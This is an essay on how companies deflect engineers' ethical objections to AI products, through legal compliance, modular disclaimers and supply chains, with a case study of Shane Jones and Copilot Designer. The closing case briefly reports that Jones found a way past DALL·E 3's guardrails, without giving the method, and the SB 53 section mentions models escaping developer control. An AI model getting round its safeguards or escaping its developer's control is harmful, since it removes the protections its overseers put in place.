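Some people who build AI systems put the legal question first without a manager's prompting. For *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, Orr and Davis (2020) interviewed 21 practitioners in Australia for an average of 48 minutes each, with seven from universities, seven from the public sector and seven from private companies. They asked how fairness and ethics came into the interviewees' work, deliberately left "ethics" undefined, and then analysed whom the interviewees held responsible.

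Many interviewees assigned much of the responsibility to lawmakers. One from the public sector said the top priority for an organisation using data is "is this legal?", whereas "is it ethical?" is so nebulous that it's "nice to think about". The anti-trafficking developer E had a similar view of privacy.

An interviewee from a private company said that the firm first made sure that everything it and its clients did was legal, and then considered whether it was appropriate. This goes further than deferral to compliance, because the firm still considers whether legal work is appropriate. But the interviewee also said that clients were in charge. The firm would advise them and would refuse to break the law for them, but beyond that it was "up to the client", so the firm could only advise on ethical concerns.

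Others relied on their employer. One called their company "highly, highly ethical" and said that its motto drove the whole operation, but could not remember what the letters in the motto stood for. A developer of autonomous weapons relied on just war theory, a body of thought about when and how states may use force. That theory is specific enough for a colleague to argue that a given weapon fails to meet it, which is not possible with a motto if the engineer citing it cannot say what it stands for.

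The interviewees accepted responsibility for technical choices that only they understood, and several worried about getting them wrong. Orr and Davis describe the interviewees as "constrained autonomous agents".

The sample is small and consists of volunteers, about three-quarters of them men. The study covers where practitioners think responsibility lies, but does not follow what happened when one of them objected. It helps explain deferral, because a manager who answers "legal has approved it" may be talking to an engineer who already thinks legal approval is the main question.

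### How companies shape what counts as compliance

A reviewer checks a project against the rules as the company understands them, and companies have considerable influence over what the rules come to mean. The sociologist Lauren Edelman identified this process in US employment law. In *Working Law* (2016), she calls it *legal endogeneity* because the law's meaning comes partly from inside the organisations it is supposed to regulate.

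The process starts with a vague law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without defining it, so personnel staff and company lawyers had to tell employers what to do. They presented the law mainly as a risk of being sued. Employers responded with anti-discrimination policies, training sessions, diversity officers and complaint procedures, which spread from company to company. Employees took their complaints to the new offices first, so managers were now applying the law from day to day.

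Judges then began to mention these arrangements in their rulings. Later they counted them as evidence on whether the employer had discriminated, and some eventually treated their existence as sufficient evidence that it had not. A company could therefore improve its position in court by setting up a complaints board, even if the board rejected every complaint.

For *Employers' Handling of Discrimination Complaints* (1991), Edelman, Erlanger and Lande interviewed the people in charge of complaints at ten large employers in the American Midwest, including two hospitals, a bank and a bottling company. Nine of the ten said that avoiding lawsuits was a major reason for having an internal procedure, but none of them applied the legal tests for discrimination when deciding a case. They looked for any problem they could fix, and most often found poor management, a personality clash or an employee's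 personal troubles. One investigated a sexual harassment complaint, concluded that the accused man was "putting down everybody", and brought in a psychologist to teach the group to work as a team.

This is nearly the reverse of deferral to compliance, because the employee claimed a legal right and the company treated the claim as an interpersonal problem. In both cases, though, the department replaces the complaint with something it knows how to handle. If an engineer objects to a product, a compliance office might find that the product is lawful, while a personnel office might find that the engineer and the manager have communication problems.

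Employees also benefited from these procedures. Six of the ten employers usually closed a case within two weeks, far faster than a court, and they could fix problems that were not illegal. But they did not publicize the results. One company dismissed a man for sexual harassment and told employees only that he no longer worked there, so the next person with a similar complaint had no precedent to cite. Edelman and colleagues could not tell how often the companies had relabelled real discrimination, because they had only the complaint handlers' accounts.

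*Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) applies Edelman's theory to privacy work, much of it in technology companies. It draws on interviews with engineers, lawyers, privacy staff and sellers of compliance products, as well as a survey, conferences and trade publications. Privacy law is vague, as the theory requires. The GDPR calls for privacy "by design" but doesn't make clear what that involves. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US privacy regulator, has demanded "adequate" notice to consumers but has never defined the term. The commission brought only about ten privacy cases a year, so a company's own reading of the law could become standard practice long before any judge or regulator considered it.

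According to Waldman, some of the professionals who supplied these readings saw their task as protecting the company from lawsuits and fines. Training sessions, audits and paper trails then replaced protection for users. In a later article, *Privacy, Practice, and Performance* (2022), Waldman adds that people who repeatedly complete privacy assessments come to think that "filling out documents is privacy law". A reviewer who thinks this way will approve any project that has an assessment, whatever the assessment found.

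Some of Waldman's evidence supports the theory less well than the rest. Waldman cites the US standards agency as an example of concern for the company's risk, but the quoted passage covers risk "to the organization or to individuals". Waldman also reports a study in which Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers. These officers treated the law as a minimum, and several described themselves as stewards of people's data. But Bamberger and Mulligan had chosen officers known as leaders in the field, who were presumably better than average.

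Both accounts can be true. In earlier interviews, Waldman found that some engineers had a narrower idea of privacy than their privacy officers and made decisions about it case by case, often putting speed first. A conscientious privacy office can therefore set a high standard that never reaches the product. Waldman also thinks the process is unfinished in privacy law and that lawmakers and regulators can still reverse it. Deng and colleagues suspect that something similar is beginning in responsible-AI work.

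### What a reviewer can check before the AI Act's high-risk duties apply

The result of a compliance review can depend heavily on its date, as the EU's AI Act shows. The act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software that screens job applicants or scores people's creditworthiness. Their providers will have to manage risks throughout the product's life, check their training data, keep records, and design the system so that people can oversee it. Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week before that date, an amendment came into force that postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026).

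An engineer at a company whose software rejects job applicants might object that recruiters never look at the rejected applications. Under the original timetable, a reviewer considering that objection in December 2026 would have had to check the product against the act's requirement for human oversight. The new timetable puts that requirement another year away, even though the software treats applicants the same way.

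The reviewer can still check the system against other rules. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone, which may well include these rejections. Discrimination law applies to software as it does to recruiters. The postponed duties are already published, so a company can adopt them early as its own standard. But it has less reason to do so because the duties mostly won't apply to systems already on the market when they start, unless the design later changes significantly. A company that launches its product now could avoid them for years.

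One of the act's outright bans, which have applied since February 2025, covers AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to their "social or economic situation" by distorting their behaviour in a way that is likely to cause significant harm. A model that finds people heading into ruinous debt so that a lender can advertise to them comes close to this. Whether the ban applied would depend on the adverts and on whether anyone used the model in the EU. But a reviewer whose form covers only data sources, ethnicity and licences would never consider it. If the reviewer had read the objection in the contractor's own words, they might have noticed a legal problem too.

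A manager might tell the engineer at the hiring company that nobody has to provide human oversight until December 2027. This is correct under the AI Act, but it does not answer the objection. The EU gave companies more time partly because the technical standards they were supposed to follow were late, and it did not decide that oversight is unnecessary. The manager could openly make the same case for more time: "You're right that someone should look at these applications, and we need until March to build that." This would answer the objection directly, and in March the engineer could check whether the answer had been honest.

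### When a company must reply

An engineer who sends a concern to review may never learn the outcome. Laws on whistleblowing (reporting wrongdoing or danger at work) can require a company to respond, but only to certain concerns.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers that train AI models with the largest amounts of computing power. Its whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report that the developer has broken the act's safety and transparency rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". This means a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a kind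 listed in the act, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. They must send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response. The reported danger need not be illegal, so in this respect the law goes further than a compliance check.

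The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers many more people, including contractors, and requires private employers with 50 or more workers to set up a reporting channel. The report must concern a breach of EU law in a listed area, such as product safety, consumer protection or data protection. Since August 2026, the directive has also explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act. Conduct that defeats a rule's purpose counts as a breach, even if it follows the rule's wording. The employer must acknowledge a report within seven days and, within a further three months, tell the person what it is doing about the report and why.

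The table applies both laws to four concerns.

| Concern | SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive |
|---|---|---|
| A very large model could help someone make a biological weapon | Covered, if an employee responsible for such risks reports it | Covered if the developer is breaching its AI Act duties |
| Recruiters never see the applicants whom software rejects | Not covered | Covered if this breaches data protection law; the AI Act's oversight duty does not apply yet |
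| A loan campaign targets people heading into ruinous debt | Not covered | Covered if it breaches consumer law or an AI Act ban |
| The company sells lawful navigation software for military drones | Not covered | Not covered |

Military uses were the most common concern in the survey by Widder and colleagues, but neither law entitles an engineer who objects to a lawful military use to a reply. To get a reply about the loan campaign, the contractor would have to present the objection as a suspected breach of the law. Even then, the employer could write back, "We have checked the campaign against consumer law and it complies, so we are closing the case." That reply gives reasons and meets the deadline. If the contractor's real objection was that the campaign is unethical, the reply is also an example of deferral to compliance.

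### Regulation as a way to get resources

People who do responsible-AI work report that regulation is one of their strongest arguments for getting money and attention. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners cite legal risk to managers who would otherwise regard the work as optional, and that this works particularly well in companies with an established legal department. A law can help before it applies, because companies prepare for it. One private-sector interviewee in Australia said a chief executive might even welcome a rule because it lets the company take a moral position without having to defend it to shareholders.

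The same literature is full of complaints about box-ticking, with practitioners fearing that documentation becomes something they produce only for the record. Some of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed covered finance, recruitment and healthcare, where privacy and discrimination laws already applied and regulation should have been most useful. Companies in these industries often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it.

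Both sets of reports come from practitioners describing their own workplaces, and they are compatible. Companies pay for what regulation requires. If a rule requires a document, the company will fund the document, and a good specialist may manage to do some real testing while preparing it. Citing the law therefore helps a fairness specialist who needs a budget. It is much less useful to an engineer who thinks the product should not exist, unless the product is one of the few that the law bans.

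Postponing a deadline presumably weakens arguments that rely on it. A specialist who won a budget in 2025 by citing the August 2026 deadline now has to explain why the work cannot wait until the end of 2027.

### Lawful products and mistaken objections

A manager can make a respectable case for deferring to the law. Legislators, unlike engineers, answer to voters. In a company with thousands of employees, someone will object to almost anything. If a parliament debated high-interest lending at length and decided to license it, the manager may reasonably ask why one contractor's moral objection should count for more than that decision.

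This argument has some force if the legislators examined the practice that the contractor objects to and chose to allow it. But if they never considered the use of AI to find people who are about to get into ruinous debt, the manager can infer very little about their views from the fact that lending is legal.

Even when the law deliberately permits a project, the company can still choose whether to take it on. Companies often turn down lawful projects because the fee is too low or the client is difficult. A manager who would drop the loan campaign over the fee cannot claim that its legality settles whether to run it. The company may still go ahead, but it needs a reason besides the lender's licence. Gilbert, Brożek and Brożek (2023), in *Beyond Bias and Compliance*, complain that treating ethics as compliance reduces it to "what is permissible, rather than what is good". They were promoting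 their own start-up's alternative, but the distinction doesn't depend on whether their product works.

Sometimes an engineer objects on legal grounds but is mistaken about the law. For example, an engineer might object that the company is training a model on customer-service chats without the customers' consent, believing that the GDPR forbids this. Consent is only one of six grounds on which the GDPR allows the use of personal data. If a company lawyer finds that another ground applies and explains why, that directly answers the objection as stated. The EU whistleblower directive still protects someone who mistakenly reports a breach if they had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and that the directive covered it.

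But the legal point may not have been the engineer's main concern. An engineer who thinks customers would feel betrayed may say "this breaches the GDPR" because that is the surest way to get a meeting. Once the lawyer shows that it doesn't, the company closes the case and the engineer looks careless. The lawyer can avoid this by asking whether the engineer would still object if the practice were lawful, and passing any remaining objection to someone with the authority to decide it.

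Company lawyers can also be wrong, because AI rules are new and courts have not yet interpreted many of them. "Legal approved it" may mean that the law plainly allows the product, or that the lawyers expect to win if someone sues. If a manager tells the engineer only that the product was approved, the engineer cannot tell which is true.

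## Saying that the concern belongs to another team or to the customer

A legal department that approves the loan campaign has at least received the contractor's objection, even if it answers a narrower question. A modular disclaimer can leave nobody handling the objection, because the manager says whose job it is without asking them to do it. The manager may well be right about whose job it is, since companies deliberately divide up software work and engineers learn early to leave other people's parts alone.

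### How a rule about code became a rule about responsibility

Software is *modular* when people can work on one part without knowing how the others work internally. David Parnas gave the classic argument for modular design in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), which compares two ways of dividing up a small program that produces an alphabetical index. In the first version, each module carries out a step in the processing. In the second, each module hides a design decision from the rest, such as how the program stores lines of text. Changing the storage format would mean altering every module in the first version, but only one in the second.

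AI products rely heavily on this kind of division. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, give the example of a power plant whose cameras detect people at its perimeter. The vision model may begin as academic research. Someone then puts a trained version in an open-source library, and a systems integrator adapts it to the plant's equipment. The integrator saves a great deal of time by not having to understand the research.

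Modules connect through an interface that specifies their inputs and outputs. Here, the inputs are pictures and the outputs are the positions of people. The interface doesn't specify who those people are or why anyone wants to find them, because the code runs the same way whether the camera is used to guard a turbine hall or to follow a union organiser home. An engineer can do excellent work on the model for years without either question coming up.

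Thinking "I don't need to know how the other parts work" can easily lead to thinking "what the other parts do is not my concern". Parnas's argument supports only the first idea, as advice about code. Hiding a storage format makes the format safer to change, but hiding a product's use from the people who help build it mainly makes it harder for them to object. Besides modularity, Widder and Nafus mention "the crude facts of profit incentives" as a cause.

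In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described a related difficulty, the *problem of many hands*. When many people contribute to a harm, it is hard to say who should answer for it. Her main example was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Three of them died. The causes included coding errors, unhelpful error messages, poor testing and a missing hardware safeguard. No single person's mistake explained the accidents, but Nissenbaum did not conclude that nobody was responsible.

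People usually notice the problem of many hands after an accident, when they are looking for someone to hold responsible, but a modular disclaimer comes earlier, while someone could still change the product. The people involved now often work for separate companies as well. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit to how much of the supply chain each company can see.

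### Upstream, downstream and sideways

A manager at the marketing consultancy could pass the concern upstream by saying, "We didn't collect these data. The credit bureau did." The manager could also pass it downstream ("The lender decides who gets a loan") or to another team ("Ethics is the responsible-AI team's job").

Each company can describe its own part accurately while passing the concern to another. The bureau says that its customers decide how to use the data. The consultancy says that the lender decides about loans. The lender says that it only advertises to the people the consultancy's model picked out. Nobody has considered whether to look for people heading into ruinous debt.

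*Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), an early study of AI developers, found that they already left the main responsibility to the user, even when they otherwise acted responsibly. L likewise placed responsibility on the "applicator". Microsoft said in 2025 that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

Experts tend to hold AI developers more responsible for addressing risks than users. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated how responsible different groups were for addressing 24 risks. For nearly all the risks, the median rating put developers of general-purpose models between "highly" and "primarily" responsible. The median rating for users and affected people was at most moderately responsible. Regulators and governments scored about as high as developers, so the experts did not expect one group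 to do everything. These are opinions about broad categories of risk, so they can't be used to decide who should deal with a particular objection. But a model developer who says that use is solely the customer's responsibility disagrees with the typical expert.

### Views from the top, middle and bottom of the chain

Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 people with AI expertise in North America, Europe, Asia and Africa. The interviewees included employees of eight companies, from small start-ups to multinationals, as well as academics and open-source contributors. All but one were men. As in the anti-trafficking study, they were talking to a researcher rather than answering a colleague's objection.

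The interviewees thought of the AI supply chain as a funnel, with general methods that have countless possible uses at the top and finished products that have few at the bottom. They believed that people working nearer the bottom had more control over harm.

Near the top of the supply chain, one academic had developed a procedure for tuning machine-learning models and was pleased that its applications were "potentially endless". When the interviewer asked about worrying uses, he could think only of the general ways people abuse machine learning. Widder and Nafus argue that this answer leaves out his own contribution, since his procedure would also make a harmful system work better.

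Another interviewee used an analogy in which they made pipe-making equipment and a customer used it to produce gun barrels. The interviewee didn't know how to stop the harm, "because I didn't make the gun".

This argument is better than it may sound, because most pipe carries water and nobody expects the machine's maker to follow every length of it. But the maker can be complicit without having made the gun. *Digital complicity* draws on the philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, who hold that complicity involves an act that potentially contributes causally to another person's wrongdoing. Supplying the machine could be such an act. Whether the maker deserves blame would then depend on what the maker knew and could have done. A maker who sold a machine set up for rifle barrels to a known arms smuggler would have no good excuse, unlike one who sold to a plumbing supplier.

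One of the Australian practitioners interviewed by Orr and Davis made nearly the same comparison, but with their own firm as the one building guns for an army. The firm provided technology and left the decisions to others: "you just did your job and you made the tool". If this argument is as good an excuse for the gun maker as for the maker of pipe machinery, it doesn't help in deciding which of them should ask about the customer.

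An engineer in the middle of the supply chain combined open-source components into machine-translation benchmarks, programs that demonstrate how fast and accurately a system translates. He did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework because it came from an open-source project. He also doubted that anyone would check the translations for bias, since people looked at the performance numbers. He expected any engineer who built on his work to know what bias was, and he placed "final responsibility" on the client who deployed the service. But he could have chosen another framework or tested this one.

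Widder and Nafus remark that he seemed to be stating facts and not making excuses. He had begun the interview by apologising that his "very simple" project had little to offer research on ethics. Since he seems sincere, accusing him of evasion would probably baffle him. A colleague would do better to ask who at the client checks for bias, and whether they know that he hasn't. He might name someone, or it might emerge that nobody checks. Even an accurate description of who does what doesn't settle whether someone ought to do more.

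At the bottom of the chain, a technical lead built virtual reality services for defence companies. His company vetted its customers and knew their purposes. He distrusted Facebook, which supplied the headsets, and worried about depending on it. Yet he welcomed programme managers as a "buffer" between engineers and users, because it let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects". The company was changing its procedures to keep him out of customer conversations. Control increased towards the bottom of the chain, as the interviewees expected, but even there an engineer could leave responsibility to a colleague.

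Distancing can also protect the person who does it. For *Who Should Act?*, Popova, Figueras and colleagues (2024) interviewed interaction designers and AI developers in Scandinavia and sorted their answers by whether "I", "we" or "they" should act. Saying "we" or "they" let people distance themselves from the results of their work, while saying "I" exposed them to greater emotional and material risks. An engineer who stops saying "that's the client's decision" may therefore face these risks even if nobody in the company tells them to keep quiet.

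### Who gets the ethics work

Inside a company, sideways disclaimers often reflect how managers allocate time. One of Widder and Nafus's interviewees had no time in his week for responsible AI, and nobody above him had told him to worry about it. A user-experience researcher said filling in ethics assessments was not his role. Engineers usually did it, although he was the one who talked to customers and thought he might do it better. An engineer working on body-scanning technology, by contrast, had to answer questions about the wider product and business, which he felt exceeded his authority.

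Teams often gave ethics work to people with little status. Several left it to contractors, partly because it could take far longer than expected. As one interviewee put it, "every task can be a trap". One contractor was frustrated at having to finish the ethics tasks his temporary team had left undone. A woman felt pigeonholed into "release steps", the administrative work nobody else wanted to do before a launch. A contractor can fill in a model card but is poorly placed to tell a director that the model shouldn't ship.

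The division of labour can also hide a concern from nearly everyone. A client asked one computer-vision team to track the actions of garment workers and called the project "object tracking". An engineer who inspected the client's training videos saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night. She realised the software would report workers on a break as doing nothing. Widder and Nafus think she may have been the only person on the team who looked at the footage.

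Her team didn't want the project and kept giving it low priority until the client withdrew. She was relieved, but the team had avoided the project without addressing the ethical concern. Nothing in her account suggests that anyone told the client why, so the client could take the same request to another firm.

Even a well-run governance team may receive few concerns. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, studied a technology organisation whose governance team had written templates, organised training and coached colleagues in responsible AI (RAI). The researchers observed about 22 hours of meetings and working sessions between April and November 2023, and also interviewed staff. Responsible AI came up only once in the project meetings, in passing. One data scientist skipped the fairness section of a design template, and another team filled in its templates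 afterwards to show clients that it had complied. When asked about possible concerns, a data scientist immediately replied, "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project".

That reply differs from a modular disclaimer because it denies that a concern exists. The effect is similar, though, since the governance team cannot take up a concern that nobody reports to it. Nahar and colleagues suspect that news coverage has led people to associate responsible AI with race and gender, so that a project involving neither seems exempt. They observed only one organisation and were not allowed to record the meetings.

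They then tested whether such attitudes could change. They asked 29 practitioners to look for possible harms in their own projects, first unaided and then with two AI-written stories about harm that their system might cause. Some got ordinary stories, and others got what the researchers call "sticky" ones, meant to be concrete, severe and surprising. In one example, maintenance software neglects a lift because only one disabled employee uses it, and the lift eventually traps him for hours.

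With ordinary stories, the average time people spent on the task rose from 7.5 to 8.3 minutes. With sticky stories it rose from 5.4 to 16.6 minutes, and people added an average of 1.4 new categories of harm, compared with 0.3. Only two of the 29 were openly dismissive at the start. One of them, who worked on code generation, said the usual example of biased predictions about prisoners was irrelevant to that work, but later conceded that a model could favour code written by English speakers.

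This suggests that "it doesn't apply to my model" is often a first reaction that a relevant example can change. But the participants risked nothing by listing more harms, and the study could not show whether they would challenge a manager or delay a product. Some may also have hidden their indifference from the researchers.

### Whether sound parts make a sound whole

Sound parts can still make an unsound product, so it isn't enough for each supplier to check only its own work. This makes modular disclaimers more damaging than they would otherwise be.

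Suppose an employer buys two screening tools and interviews only the applicants who pass both. Each tool passes half the men and half the women, so the ratio of selection rates is 1 for each tool. Among men, the same half passes both tools. Among women, the two results are unrelated, so only half of those who pass one tool also pass the other. The employer therefore interviews 50% of the men and 25% of the women, a ratio of 0.5, far below the four-fifths threshold. Both vendors can truthfully say that their tool selects men and women equally, and the disparity will be found only if someone tests the tools together.

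In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on what happens along a chain. They say that AI components mix more like a blended soup, while modular parts are like Lego bricks, which keep their shape when joined.

The first case study concerns explanations. For example, an employer might have to explain why its software rejected an applicant. One common method, LIME, makes many small changes to the applicant's details, records how the score changes, and fits a linear approximation to the results. If the software relies on other firms' models, testing all of them this way may require hundreds or thousands of paid queries. The employer can instead ask each supplier to explain its own model and combine the explanations using the chain rule from calculus.

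Each explanation contains a small error, and the errors compound. Hopkins and colleagues prove an upper limit on the expected error for a chain in which each model has one supplier. In simplified form, each extra link turns a limit *e* into

*c* × *e* + *a*

where *c* is how much the link can magnify the error it receives and *a* is the error it can add. With invented values of 1.5 for *c*, 1 for *a* and 1 for the starting limit, the limit after four links is about 13.2. If *c* is below 1, it levels off instead of growing without end.

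The researchers also simulated chains of small neural networks on artificial data and compared the combined explanations with ones computed with access to the whole system. The two diverged more as the chains became longer and each model had more suppliers. Applicants who followed the combined explanations would also have had to change more about themselves to get a different decision. The simulations can't show how large the effect is in real hiring, but they show how a supplier could pass the duty to explain to a customer who can't reliably fulfill it.

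The second case study concerns fairness. The researchers trained more than 10,000 models to tell land birds from water birds in photographs. The background, land or water, stood in for a sensitive attribute such as race, since it should not affect the answer. They first trained base models under fairness requirements of varying strictness. They then fine-tuned these models (trained them further on new data), as a customer might do with its own fairness requirement.

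Fine-tuning could make a fair base model unfair, but the supplier's choices still restricted the customer. The stricter the supplier's fairness requirement, the worse the trade-off between accuracy and fairness in the final models, and this requirement affected the trade-off more than the customer's did. Hopkins and colleagues stress that this is not a reason to avoid making base models fair, since they expect any design choice to have downstream consequences.

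Bird photographs differ greatly from loan applications, but the result counts against disclaimers by both customers and suppliers. A customer can't assume that a product is fair because the supplier's model was, and a supplier can't say that fairness is entirely up to the customer when its own choices limit what the customer can achieve.

### When passing a concern on is the right response

Engineers can't supervise everyone else's work, and they would often do it badly if they tried. Hopkins and colleagues describe specialisation as a sign that the industry is maturing, and point out that it lowers costs. Specialisation can also protect people. One student Widder and Nafus interviewed was building software to detect cancer and did not know how the X-ray machine affected his images. Patients are safer if he asks someone who understands the machine than if he tries to answer the question himself.

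Handing a concern to another team or to the customer is legitimate when the receiver has the knowledge and authority to deal with it and agrees to decide what to do about it, whether or not they agree with the objection. An email to a shared inbox doesn't count as a handoff until somebody replies.

Engineers who see a problem with an AI system often lack the authority to stop the project. An interviewee in Orr and Davis's study said that accountability never came up with clients, who "don't understand what they don't understand". Because a client can stop the project but may not know what to worry about, engineers handing over a system have to explain where the data came from, what they tested and what still bothers them.

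Sometimes a concern should go to a supplier. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, points out that the firms closest to customers may lack the power, access or capability to fix a problem, so they need a way to send it back to the supplier who can. Brown gives the example of a company that sells hospitals software for finding cancer in lung X-rays and buys a speech model to transcribe doctors' comments. Suppose a hospital reports that the software mishears doctors with certain accents. The company may be unable to retrain the speech model, but instead of just saying that it doesn't make the model, it can send examples to the supplier, find someone there who agrees to investigate, and warn its other hospitals in the meantime.

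A concern can get lost in a long chain of people even when each of them is fairly reliable. For example, the contractor's objection to the debt model might have to go from the contractor to an account manager, then to the consultancy's director, the lender's marketing department and finally the lender's credit-risk team. If the concern has an 80% chance of being passed on at each of these four handoffs, it has about a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of reaching the credit-risk team.

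Following up makes a concern much more likely to arrive. If each sender checks whether it has arrived and, if not, tries once more with the same chance of success, each handoff works 96% of the time. The concern then reaches the credit-risk team about 85% of the time. These percentages are invented. A concern can also change along the way. "We are looking for people heading into ruinous debt" might arrive as "some of these customers may default", which the lender already knows and accounts for in its interest rates.

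The team or customer that receives the concern may also refuse to handle it. If the credit-risk team says that marketing is not its responsibility, the concern returns to the consultancy, which still has to decide whether to build the model.

### An open-source maintainer who cannot see the users

These conditions are hardest to meet for someone who gives software away. For example, a volunteer might maintain a free face-detection library, which finds faces in pictures without identifying them and is used by thousands of projects. A contributor objects that a surveillance company has built it into a system for following members of an ethnic minority. The maintainer has no contract with the company and may not know its name, and the licence lets anyone use the code. The maintainer has nobody suitable to hand the concern to, since the surveillance company is very unlikely to act on it.

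"You can't control what people do" is a common reply in open source, and one of Widder and Nafus's interviewees gave it almost word for word. It is more accurate for open source developers than for a company that vets its buyers. But a volunteer is easier to hold responsible than an engineer at a large firm, because everyone can see who wrote which lines of code. *Ethical Considerations Towards Protestware* (2023) contrasts a company whose self-driving car injures a pedestrian, where it is hard to find the responsible engineer, with a volunteer who adds a few lines to stop a library from working in certain regions.

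Blocking the surveillance company's region would also cut off hospitals and students there, and the company could delete the blocking code. A licence that forbids surveillance would give the maintainer legal grounds to object, but a volunteer is unlikely to sue. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, also rejects licences that restrict what software can be used for. Older copies would stay available under the old terms.

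The maintainer still controls the next release. One of Widder and Nafus's interviewees had worked on a team that removed parts of its tooling because they made it too easy to turn face detection into face recognition. The team knew that anyone could still train a recognition model, but doing so would take more work. Another interviewee's company offered its framework both as open source and as a download that required an email address. The interviewee preferred the download because the company then knew who its users were.

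So the maintainer doesn't have to answer for every use of the library, but should answer for what goes into it. A direct answer might be, "I won't add the matching feature, and I'm keeping the detector because rescue teams and photographers need it." If the maintainer says only that users are responsible, the contributor has no decision or reason to challenge, and the concern goes no further because no one else will receive it.

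### Located accountability

Widder and Nafus take their proposed remedy from the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who studied technology design at Xerox. Her idea of *located accountability* (2002) is that people should answer for their work from the position they occupy, with the partial knowledge they have there. She wanted designers to see their work less as making separate devices and more as "entry into the networks of working relations". People don't have to foresee every use, but they do have to know whose work comes before and after theirs and stay in touch with them.

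Widder and Nafus describe three ways to do this, which differ in how much of the modular system they keep. The mildest is a model card that is passed along with the model, to which each firm adds what it learns. In a stronger version, contracts would include obligations and customers would question their suppliers, for instance about whether the people who labelled the data got a decent wage. The most radical is to give up general-purpose modules and build software with the people it is for. Mary Gray's team did this with community health workers in North Carolina who were trying to make access to vaccines fairer. They met weekly for 19 months and biweekly for another six, and the resulting software was a patient intake form.

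Several interviewees would have welcomed even the milder versions. One wanted his employer to tell him where his software was used and for what purpose. Another learned from an executive announcement that the company had cancelled two of his team's large contracts over ethical concerns. He agreed with the decision but wished he could have taken part in it. The garment-worker case also supports Suchman's argument. The engineer recognised the problem only because she had watched the people in the videos.

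Growth makes such relationships hard to keep up. An interviewee who worked on a machine-learning framework knew all its current clients and was confident that none did anything harmful. His company hoped to reach 10,000 clients, and he expected to lose track of them by then. Few companies will spend two years in meetings over a form, but they could reserve such effort for products that can do serious harm.

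Better relationships between firms may also leave out the people the product affects. The consultancy and the lender could talk every day without either meeting a borrower. In Do-Ngoc and Carmel's anti-trafficking study, an interviewee identified as O tried to close a similar gap by adding workers' own knowledge to the monitoring of corporate supply chains, and asked, "Who knows more about what's happening than anybody else?" But consulting people doesn't guarantee that they will have influence, given how readily the people Widder interviewed discounted experience.

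Widder and Nafus offer located accountability as a direction to try, and nobody has yet tested whether it reduces harm. It is best suited to concerns that get lost because people don't know who has them or who could act. If the consultancy had to speak to the lender's credit-risk staff and a few debt advisers before accepting the contract, it could no longer say that what happens to borrowers was somebody else's concern, though it could still take the contract.

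## Public cases from first objection to outcome

The replies to the marketing contractor are invented, and most of the real replies so far are engineers' recollections of what a manager told them. When a dispute becomes public, the company often answers in writing, so anyone can compare its answer with the objection. Two disputes at Microsoft and one at Google have enough of both sides on record to follow from start to finish. A fourth, at OpenAI, is useful because the company renegotiated a contract within days, although customers objected as well as staff.

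### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

In late 2023 Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, found a way past some of the guardrails on DALL·E 3, OpenAI's text-to-image model, while testing image generators on his own initiative. Microsoft used the model in its own image generator, Copilot Designer. According to GeekWire, Jones told his managers on 1 December, and they asked him to log the problem in the company's security incident system too. The security desk replied the same day that it watched for threats to Microsoft's network and user accounts, that the problem didn't seem to affect either, and that he could submit feedback on OpenAI's website. It then closed the case.

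The desk's reply was an almost pure modular disclaimer. The desk may have described its job correctly, but it sent Jones away without finding anyone to take up his concern. He wrote to OpenAI on 9 December and says he got no response.

After further tests, Jones concluded that DALL·E 3 was a public safety risk, and on 14 December he published an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to suspend the model. His manager soon told him that Microsoft's legal department demanded that he delete the post immediately and would email him its reasons. Jones deleted it, but he says he never received the reasons, although he asked for them repeatedly.

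At this point, the company stopped Jones from saying in public that the product was not acceptable. Lawyers were involved, but this was not deferral to compliance, because nobody told him that a review had found the product acceptable. It was not technical reframing or a modular disclaimer either.

On 30 January 2024 Jones wrote to members of Congress and to Washington state's attorney general. Explicit fake images of Taylor Swift had spread online the week before, and the news site 404 Media had linked them to a group whose tools included Microsoft's. Microsoft then replied publicly that it had investigated his report and confirmed that his techniques "did not bypass our safety filters" in any of its image products. It later added that it had sent him to OpenAI because his report "concerned an OpenAI product". It said one of its senior product leaders had also passed his feedback to OpenAI,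 which investigated right away. OpenAI also said that the technique did not bypass its safety systems.

If the product leader did get OpenAI to investigate, Microsoft eventually passed the concern on more or less properly, and "modular disclaimer" describes only the security desk's reply. But Microsoft did not say when OpenAI was asked to investigate, and Jones said neither company had got back to him.

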